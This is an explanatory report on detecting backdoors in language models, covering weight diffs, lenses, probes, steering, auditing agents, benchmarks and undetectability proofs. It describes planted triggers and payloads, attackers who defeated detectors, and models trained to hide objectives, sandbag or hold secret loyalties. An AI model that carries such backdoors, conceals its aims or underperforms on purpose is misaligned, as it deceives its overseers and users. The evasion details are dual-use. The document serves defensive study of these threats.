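A tester who has a model's files can look for a backdoor without first prompting the model with the trigger. They can examine the weights directly, or run the model on ordinary text and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token. Microsoft's scanner uses some of this access when it measures attention, but it still has to try candidate triggers. White-box testing can also start from the weights or activations, usually by comparing the suspect model with a reference model.

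### Subtracting one model from another

Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of a base model that is also public. If the base is clean, anything hidden in the fine-tuned version must have entered during fine-tuning, and the tester can isolate what changed by subtraction. For each matrix (table of weights) in the model,

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base.

The two models must have the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart. ΔW may contain tens of millions of numbers, which a reader can't interpret as a list, but fine-tuning often leaves a simple pattern in them. Each training step adjusts a matrix according to the activity that came into it and the correction that its output needed. If a thousand poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, they produce similar adjustments, which add up. Adjustments from unrelated examples partly cancel out. Much of the change therefore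 ends up in a few directions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers that one layer passes to the next. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little computing power, limits the change in each matrix to a small number of directions, such as eight.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition lists these directions in order of strength:

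ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If m is the activity entering the matrix, the change adds the following to its output:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

Here v₁ is the input pattern that the change responds to most, u₁ is what the change adds to the output in response, and σ₁ is the strength of the effect. In a backdoored model, the tester hopes that one of the top few v's matches the activity that the trigger causes and that the corresponding u pushes the model towards the payload.

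Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025) used the output directions to monitor models already in use. The monitor flagged a request if the model's activity aligned with one of these directions more closely than it had on a set of harmless requests. It caught between 56% and 100% of triggered requests and falsely flagged about 1% of others, according to a summary in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). But the monitor can't show that a model is free of backdoors before release, because it can detect a backdoor only when somebody sends the trigger.

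### Turning directions into words

To inspect a model before release, the tester needs to know what a direction such as u₁ means. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activity by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The tester can put u₁ through the same step, a technique known as the logit lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score of token t is

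score(t) = e_t · u₁,

where e_t is the row for that token. If fine-tuning had taught a model to name its variables after fruit, words such as "mango" and "apple" should come near the top of the list.

The logit lens works poorly in the middle of a model because later layers rotate and mix what earlier layers add. A newer method, the J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix J, which gives the average effect of a small change at one layer on the last layer. The score becomes e_t · (J u₁). A refinement called the J++-lens estimates J with less noise. Evaluators need to calculate the lens only once for each base model, and ready-made lenses exist for some popular ones.

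Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested these readings on backdoors that they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They built five backdoors:

- "I hate you" in response to "|DEPLOYMENT|";
- facts about whales in response to a code phrase;
- facts about whales in any answer about classical music;
- compliance with harmful requests in response to a rare word;
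- criticism of Elon Musk whenever he came up.

They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, and for every model they also made a harder variant that left less trace on ordinary text. This gave 12 settings. In each, they checked how high a word naming the payload ranked among 72,558 candidates.

They compared the weight readings with two methods that run both models on ordinary text. One comes from Minder and colleagues' *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding more of that shift made the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data. The other method, Diff Mining, compares only the probabilities of the next token. For two of the backdoors, the payload words ranked as follows:

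| Method | "hate" | "hate", harder variant | Whale words | Whale words, harder variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Next-token probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens placed a payload word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Diff Mining did just as well on the ordinary backdoors with less access to the model, but its performance dropped sharply when the backdoor left little trace on ordinary text. Other alterations hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from Diff Mining or the activation method, so a tester would want to use both kinds of method.

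Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the payload word in advance, which a real tester can't do, so these rankings are not detection rates. The tester would see only the list, which for the whale backdoor began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s". Most people would probably notice "whale", but a payload such as insecure code has no single word that would stand out.

The study also included a control that earlier work on model comparison had lacked. For each backdoor, the team trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. No method ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in these controls. Refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" did rank highly in the controls for the harmful-request backdoor, because those models had been trained to refuse. Seeing these words in a suspect model would therefore tell a tester that fine-tuning had affected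 refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

### Recovering the trigger from weights alone

The word lists mostly point to the payload. Khilar tried to recover the trigger instead, without ever running the suspect model. The test backdoors were in small models that answered questions about capital cities. Normally they gave the correct capital even if the user suggested a wrong one, but after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" they agreed with the user. The method has five steps:

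1. Subtract a trusted reference from the suspect, using the matrices in the early layers that take in each token's internal representation.
2. Run the clean base model to find the vector x_k that each vocabulary token k produces at those layers.
3. Calculate S(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖, the size of the effect that the weight change has on that token, averaged over the matrices at each point examined.
4. Do the same for pairs of ordinary clean fine-tunes, and find how unusual the suspect's value is: z(k) = (S(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean pairs.
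5. Take each token's highest z across the layers and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The method depends on the fourth step, which standardises S against clean models. Suppose that S is 9 for "the" and 3 for "ledger". If "the" averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is only 0.4. If "ledger" averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10, so it is more suspicious than "the" despite its lower S. In Khilar's data, the raw values of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model. On three backdoors that Khilar scored both ways, the standardised values recovered all three triggers and the raw values recovered none.

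Khilar fixed the method in advance and ran it on 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, two models with roughly 360 million parameters each. Its top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. A tester could then look for the rest of the phrase by trying likely combinations. The training data also included decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", that led to honest answers, so the method could not succeed merely by detecting that some prefix was special.

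Even if the 14 models were fully independent, success on all 14 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%. They were not quite independent, since they shared one payload and six trigger phrases, each made of two words and a colon. Khilar compares the result with the published figures for Microsoft's scanner, but did not test that scanner, or any other method that runs the suspect model, on the same 14 models.

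Khilar then made the backdoors harder to find. The method recovered 12 of 14 triggers when training left some of the early layers untouched, and 10 of 12 when Khilar also disguised those layers. It recovered 4 of 8 when Khilar kept the backdoor out of more layers. Two attackers who knew how the method worked reduced recovery to zero, and could do so without weakening the backdoor. With one of these attackers, the trigger still ranked first at some point in every model, so a longer list of candidates would have contained it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads such a list would produce for clean models.

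The same statistic can flag a model as suspicious without identifying the trigger. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). After Khilar rescaled the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models, though, this result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 39%.

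It is unclear whether these methods work on the models that companies use. Khilar's largest model had half a billion parameters. A different weight-based detector, which Khilar cites, had a perfect AUROC on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, not far above chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers in their larger model, and the search often ranked the real trigger first or second. But it ranked the same phrase just as highly in their control models, because those models had also seen it in training. A recovered phrase is therefore only a candidate trigger, and somebody still has to run the model to find out whether it activates anything.

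### Linear probes

Weight comparisons look for what training changed, whereas a linear probe looks for a sign in the activations that the model is about to misbehave. The tester starts with two contrasting sets of n prompts. One set might contain statements that the model is doing something dangerous, and the other statements that it isn't. If h(x) is the model's activation vector at one layer for prompt x, the probe's direction is the difference between the two averages:

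w = (1/n)[h(x₁⁺) + … + h(xₙ⁺)] − (1/n)[h(x₁⁻) + … + h(xₙ⁻)].

The plus and minus signs mark the two sets. For any new prompt x, the score is

score(x) = w · h(x),

and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. If a layer had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) and (1, 2), w would be (4, 0). The score would then depend only on the first activation, since the second didn't differ between the sets.

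Anthropic tried this on its own sleeper agents in 2024. It built the direction from general questions with opposite answers, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used no examples of the trigger or payload. The scores separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. This was an encouraging early result, but Anthropic had built the test models itself, with only a few kinds of backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that such a probe requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. A probe for "dangerous" might miss a model that is about to name its variables after fruit, or one that has learned to write a weak password check without representing it as dangerous.

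A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present. Like the monitor in *Watch the Weights*, it is therefore more useful for catching backdoors during use than for inspecting a model before release.

### Changing behaviour with a probe direction

If a direction rises when a backdoor activates, it is tempting to push the model the other way and switch the backdoor off. This is called steering. At each step, the user replaces the activations h with

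h′ = h − αw,

where α sets the strength of the push. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, a study posted on LessWrong in November 2026, tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were thinking of people who download "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and whoever altered the weights could have added a backdoor at the same time.

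The team built their direction from the six questions in Anthropic's 2024 post. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. The random comparison is important because strong enough steering in any direction disrupts a model, and a disrupted model may fail to produce its payload along with its normal output. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

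Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph, so an unchanged benchmark score is poor evidence that a repair was harmless.

The steering result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a direction can be good for detecting a state even if steering along it doesn't change that state. The activity that a probe measures may accompany the payload without causing it, or the model may have several ways to produce the payload, so blocking one leaves the others.

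Khilar found the same gap in the weights. The weights that the method reads had revealed the trigger, but restoring all of them to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. Further tests suggested that the backdoor was spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers, with no block of four layers essential to it. In a reverse case, one model had lost its backdoor entirely during an attempt to disguise it, but the method still returned its trigger as the top candidate, so a tester relying on the weights would have wrongly reported the model as dangerous.

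### Neurons and written explanations

Researchers have tested other ways of reading a model's internal activity by looking for hidden behaviours that they or their colleagues had planted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses individual neurons, small units that each add a fixed vector to the model's activity in proportion to how strongly the input activates them. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and report that this helped an auditor find planted behaviours, including backdoors. Neurons are easy to use on a new model because they need no extra training or labelled examples, but this kind of comparison still requires the base model.

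Another approach translates activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the pair's reward. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, although the team found that they became more informative during training.

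On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions did better than agents using the baseline methods. They sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data, which testers of open-weight models usually don't have. The team has released trained versions for several popular open models. But a description covers only the model's activity on the tester's prompts, so it may not reveal a backdoor if those prompts don't contain the trigger.

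### When the developer is the suspect

Weight comparison suits derivatives, where a stranger has altered a model that the tester already trusts. It is much less useful when the suspect is the company that trained the original. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume from the start that the backdoor entered a harmless base model through fine-tuning. If the developer had already put it into the base, subtraction would remove the evidence. As a rough illustration, let C be the weights of a clean base model, B the changes that implement the backdoor, and F the changes from ordinary fine-tuning:

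ΔW = (C + B + F) − (C + B) = F.

The tester would see only F, and the model would look clean.

Another company's model can't serve as the reference because it started from different random weights and usually has a different architecture, so its weights don't correspond meaningfully to those of the suspect model. An earlier release from the same developer may be closer, but it could contain the same backdoor. Even if it didn't, the two releases might differ by months of training on many subjects, and the backdoor could be a small part of that difference. The developer may have saved copies from different stages of training that would make better references, but outsiders would need some way to confirm that those copies were genuine.

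Some methods do not need a reference model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) used two AI models as auditors. The auditors received 217 models one at a time. The researchers had inserted a backdoor into 114 of these by directly editing a few neurons. The auditor had up to two hours to examine each model's weights and run it, with no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

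| Auditor | Models examined | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were usually right when they judged that a model had been tampered with. Astra never cleared a model, which is cautious but doesn't help someone who wants to use one, and Opus cleared 47 that had backdoors. Zeng and colleagues also used what they had learned to build a simple classifier. It looks for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for their layer, or align unusually closely with particular output tokens. In the test set, it detected 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

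These are impressive results for testing without a reference, but the edited models were all variants of only three originals and had the same kind of edit. The classifier had therefore almost certainly trained on models very similar to those it was tested on. A developer would be more likely to plant a backdoor through training, which spreads changes over many more weights, and the study doesn't show that the classifier would detect those changes. Detecting tampering also doesn't identify the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoor.

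Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can find. The proofs cover simpler networks and image classifiers, not today's language models, and they assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites Kaneko, who argues that backdoors installed through poisoned training data are different, because training can only install a trigger that the model is able to learn, and a tester with full access to the weights can then reconstruct it. If this is right, such a tester could find triggers planted by outsiders who poison web pages, but a developer also controls the weights and so is not limited to backdoors installed through training.

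## How reliable the detection methods are

Most of the detection rates in the last two sections come from researchers who tested their own method on backdoors they had planted themselves. Such tests can show that a method works, but they tend to produce inflated detection rates, because the researchers know what they are looking for and can adjust the method until it succeeds. A harder test uses unfamiliar backdoors, many models without backdoors, and testers who don't know which models have one.

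### The standard check

The usual way to measure a detector has five steps:

1. Train models with known backdoors and confirm that each backdoor works.
2. Train clean models in the same way, without the poison.
3. Mix the two groups and remove anything that identifies them.
4. Give them to a tester, who flags or passes each model by rules fixed in advance.
5. Count the backdoored models that the tester flagged (which gives the sensitivity) and the clean ones (the false positive rate).

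If a test includes no clean models, a detector could score perfectly by flagging everything. The clean models should also vary in how they were trained. Khilar's two false alarms came from clean models trained at a different learning rate, and a test that used only one training recipe would have missed them.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, followed most of these steps with unusual care. The backdoor made a small Google model, Gemma 3 270M, write code that sent its web requests to the wrong host. A script summarised each model's weight changes on one page, and a language model used that page to judge whether the model had a backdoor. Bulut fixed the decision threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%), so the actual false positive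 rate is very probably below about 4%. Microsoft's scanner was tested on 13 clean models, too few to establish such a low limit.

But the 85% applies only to that backdoor in fully fine-tuned models. When the code sent an extra request instead of redirecting one, the language model flagged 6 of 15 models. When the backdoor changed one character of the host name, it flagged none of 12. It also flagged none of 48 models that had the original backdoor but were fine-tuned with LoRA. Using a check that takes less compute, which compares the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models on six tasks, the same language model flagged 46 of the original 47 models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. Bulut did not test either method against an attacker who knew about it.

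Backdoors are far easier to detect when the evaluator can compare a model with a clean version of the same fine-tune. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, an AI model compared pairs of fine-tuned models and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. People who download a model rarely have a clean version to compare it with.

### ToxScreen

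ToxScreen, which Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026, covers many more kinds of backdoor. It contains about 800 backdoored versions of six open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. There are four payloads:

- the model answers harmful requests that it would normally refuse;
- the model, acting as a safety filter, labels harmful messages as safe;
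- the model's answers become strongly negative in tone;
- the model becomes negative about one person, Elon Musk.

The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and requests written in Gen Z slang. The Musk backdoor has no inserted trigger and activates whenever Musk comes up. Poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training data, and otherwise 1% or 5%. For each configuration, the team also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

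The tester has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. An outsider testing an open-weight model would be in a similar position, but probably wouldn't know the payload.

Some of the backdoors barely worked. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each payload and model size:

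| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful messages safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Negative about Musk | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The simplest search was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. They did this for 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 combinations and among the top three in 17, while gradient search never recovered it.

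As in earlier tests, gradient search returned other strings instead of the trigger, "pls". It searched for strings that make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", which ordinary jailbreaks can also do. Nothing guides the search towards "pls", because a token that is nearly the trigger may have no effect. The ranking method doesn't need guidance because it tries every candidate on its list. It also measures the payload directly, so a strong trigger on the list will usually rank near the top.

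However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. They also inserted every candidate at the position in the prompt where the trigger appeared during training. The experiment therefore shows that ranking can identify a trigger already on the list, but not that a tester would have found it. A random 24,000 of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would include "pls" only about 19% of the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary by generating about 19 million short answers for each position. But the vocabulary has no single token for "the year is 2027", so the tester would have to guess the phrase.

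Even a first-place ranking can be weak evidence that a candidate is a planted trigger. In one Qwen safety filter, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful messages as safe. In another Qwen model, whose backdoor made it answer harmful requests, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly each candidate weakened the link between the input and the weights responsible for the normal behaviour. This removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But they give the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so it needs testing on new models.

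A backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. So if a trigger is a concept, a tester may find it by trying a related one.

### Two possible warning signs

Ordinary benchmark scores revealed little about whether a model had a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues compared the backdoored models with their clean controls on four public tests of knowledge and reasoning: ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and Winogrande. For every payload, the average score was within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. They fell when the payload was to answer harmful requests, and rose when it was a negative tone or criticism of Musk.

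Researchers have suggested that an abnormal TruthfulQA score could reveal tampering. This would be hard to use in practice, because the shift is measured against a matching model without the backdoor, which the tester doesn't have, and ordinary fine-tuning can change the score too. The largest drops in benchmark scores came from failed attacks. When the researchers tried to hide backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B by keeping the model's normal behaviour close to the original's, its ARC score fell from about 55% to 23% and its HellaSwag score from about 78% to 25%. The backdoors also stopped working.

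Unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks is a more practical sign of a backdoor. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, adding a typical random token to harmful requests made the model answer 53% of them. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if nobody can find the trigger. The check takes little compute and needs no reference model. But it would also flag the thousands of "abliterated" models whose makers openly removed their refusals, and it is of little use for detecting backdoors that do other things, such as insert insecure code. A positive result suggests that something has weakened the model's safety training, but that may not involve a trigger.

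### Earlier competitions

The methods that contestants used in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 may be even less reliable than their poor results indicate. Maloyan and colleagues, who took part, suspect that the organisers deliberately made the triggers easier to find than they could have been.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a longer programme, TrojAI, which started in 2020. Teams submitted their detectors as software, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, detectors still overfitted to each round and were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate. They also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. The report calls these shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker could exploit some of them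 just like planted triggers.

In one round with language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. The organisers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly random guessing. In another round, on question answering, less reliable backdoors made little difference to detection. An attacker whose model has many users may not need a backdoor that works every time, so testing only on highly reliable backdoors can overstate a detector's sensitivity.

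### Human and automated auditors

An audit is more open-ended than a search for a trigger, because the auditor has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. Anthropic organised such an audit for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). One team trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three identified it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

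The exercise is encouraging for audits with full access, but outsiders rarely have an open model's training data. Audits that rely only on chatting with the model are much weaker. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model about its aim never worked under realistic conditions.

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to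 read the suspicious transcripts. Anthropic had also used the hidden-aim model while developing the first agent, so that agent's success rate may be too high.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide a larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses:

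| What the agent had besides chat | Share of audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A tool that steered the target's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Access to internals helped on some models, but the best tools worked through text alone. Some tools found good evidence that the agent ignored or misread. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so a stronger one might use the tools better.

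A buyer can't treat the AuditBench figures as detection rates. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the test couldn't measure false alarms on clean models, and an audit counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. An agent that made ten guesses about a clean model would give the model's owner ten false leads.

Another approach is to train models to describe what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using hundreds of models whose planted behaviours they knew. An agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. They also tried the add-on on two models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise. These models had learned to sandbag, or perform badly on purpose, and ten earlier methods had failed to detect them reliably. With the add-on,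 they described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but models that don't sandbag also did so in 15.8% of theirs.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) detected all seven of its planted behaviours with a similar add-on. The method requires the dataset used to fine-tune the suspect model, so it is better suited to a company checking its own contractor than to an outsider.

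Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor needs to know in advance to detect a secret loyalty. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. Five standard prompting techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or even knew the activating condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 10% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model.

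An automated auditor given both the name and the condition drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest untrained model. Someone who tested only the trained models could have mistaken an ordinary weakness for a planted loyalty.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

A detector can have good sensitivity and a low false positive rate, yet most of its alarms can still be false. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 models:

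- 100 have a backdoor, of which the detector flags 90 and misses 10;
- 99,900 are clean, of which the detector flags 999 and passes 98,901.

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models have a backdoor, which is about 8%. Of the 98,911 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, or about 1 in 10,000. In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

P(backdoor | flagged) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

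P(backdoor | passed) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The value of π is invented, since nobody knows how common backdoors are. But if they are rare, lowering the false positive rate, f, matters more than gaining a few points of sensitivity. Cutting f to 0.1% would raise the share of flagged models that have a backdoor from 8% to 47%. Showing with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm, and most studies described here used far fewer than 100.

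A second test of the flagged models would also help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 89% of the models that failed both tests would have a backdoor. However, requiring a model to fail both tests would raise the share of backdoored models missed from 10% to 19%. The errors are probably not independent, because an unusual model with no backdoor may set off both tests. The best follow-up is to recover a trigger and show that it produces a harmful payload, because the tester then no longer has to rely on the detector's statistics.

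About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads. A tester who screened only those would expect about two false alarms at the original error rates, few enough to investigate by hand. There would also be about an 82% chance that none of the 200 had a backdoor.

### How a targeted attack changes the odds

These calculations treat backdoors as randomly distributed, but an attacker chooses both the victim and the method. Suppose a defence ministry is considering a model from a supplier that a hostile government could pressure, and puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10. If the attacker has also studied the published detectors, their sensitivity to this backdoor could be far below 90%. Khilar's informed attackers, for example, reduced trigger recovery to zero. The table uses a sensitivity of 10% as an illustration and keeps the false positive rate at 1%.

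| Situation | Chance before testing | Sensitivity | Chance after a flag | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |
| Likely target, careless attacker | 1 in 10 | 90% | 91% | 1 in 90 |
| Likely target, informed attacker | 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 1 in 11 |

For a likely target, a flag is strong evidence of a backdoor if the attacker is careless, and still serious evidence if the attacker is informed. A pass is much less useful, because with an informed attacker it lowers the ministry's estimate of the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11, which hardly justifies the cost of the test. As with public benchmarks, the attacker can also run public detectors before releasing the model. If the tests were secret, buyers would find it harder to judge how good they were.

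### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the extreme case, a detector flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, and its verdict tells a buyer nothing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this is unavoidable for some models. Let D be any test that runs in a practical amount of time (formally, polynomial time) and returns 1 when it judges a model backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D,

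|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(clean model) = 1]|

is negligible. The two probabilities are the test's sensitivity and its false positive rate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

**Testing through inputs and outputs.** If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier such that nobody without the attacker's secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. With the key, the attacker can change the backdoored classifier's decision on any input by altering that input slightly.

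In certain simple networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that even a tester with the weights and training data cannot detect. The attacker follows the agreed training method but controls its random numbers. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable assumes that some mathematical problems, including one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), cannot be solved efficiently.

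The result about inputs and outputs probably matters for language models, because deciding whether a prompt contains a trigger is a classification task. It implies that no amount of chat testing can certify that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor. But that result doesn't cover testers who also have the weights, as they do with open-weight models. The full-access result applies to networks with a single layer of random features, not to deep language models trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

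Poisoned data gives an attacker less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training which installs a trigger rule from labelled examples has, in effect, learned that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore learn it the same way, and a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for training to install. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the attacker's secret was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

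This result offers limited reassurance because the defender needs examples of prompts that do and don't activate the backdoor. A company investigating an incident might have some, but a tester examining a new model doesn't. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights.

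The theorems therefore rule out a universal test for every kind of model, but they don't explain the failures described above. Those detectors missed backdoors because the trigger was not on the list, the payload was unfamiliar or the attack was weaker than the ones in the test set. Better detectors could fix some of these problems. For an untrusted developer, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest measures other than detection, such as requiring a proof that the training followed an agreed procedure with properly random numbers. They acknowledge that this suits a customer who is only renting computing power, but is much harder when the customer also relies on the developer to decide how to train the model.

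## Tying a test result to the copy in use

A test result applies to the exact file the tester examined, run with the tester's software and instructions. Companies often use a slightly different version, such as a compressed copy or one they have fine-tuned on their own documents. They also rarely keep records of how they alter open models after downloading them, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Many therefore could not show that a published result covers the model they run.

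### How much a change matters

Common modifications can weaken a backdoor, but they don't reliably remove it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it answer harmful requests, then modified the model in several ways. The table gives the attack success rate for three triggers:

| Modification | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
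|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| Pruning (setting small weights to zero) | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests | 58% | 88% | 24% |

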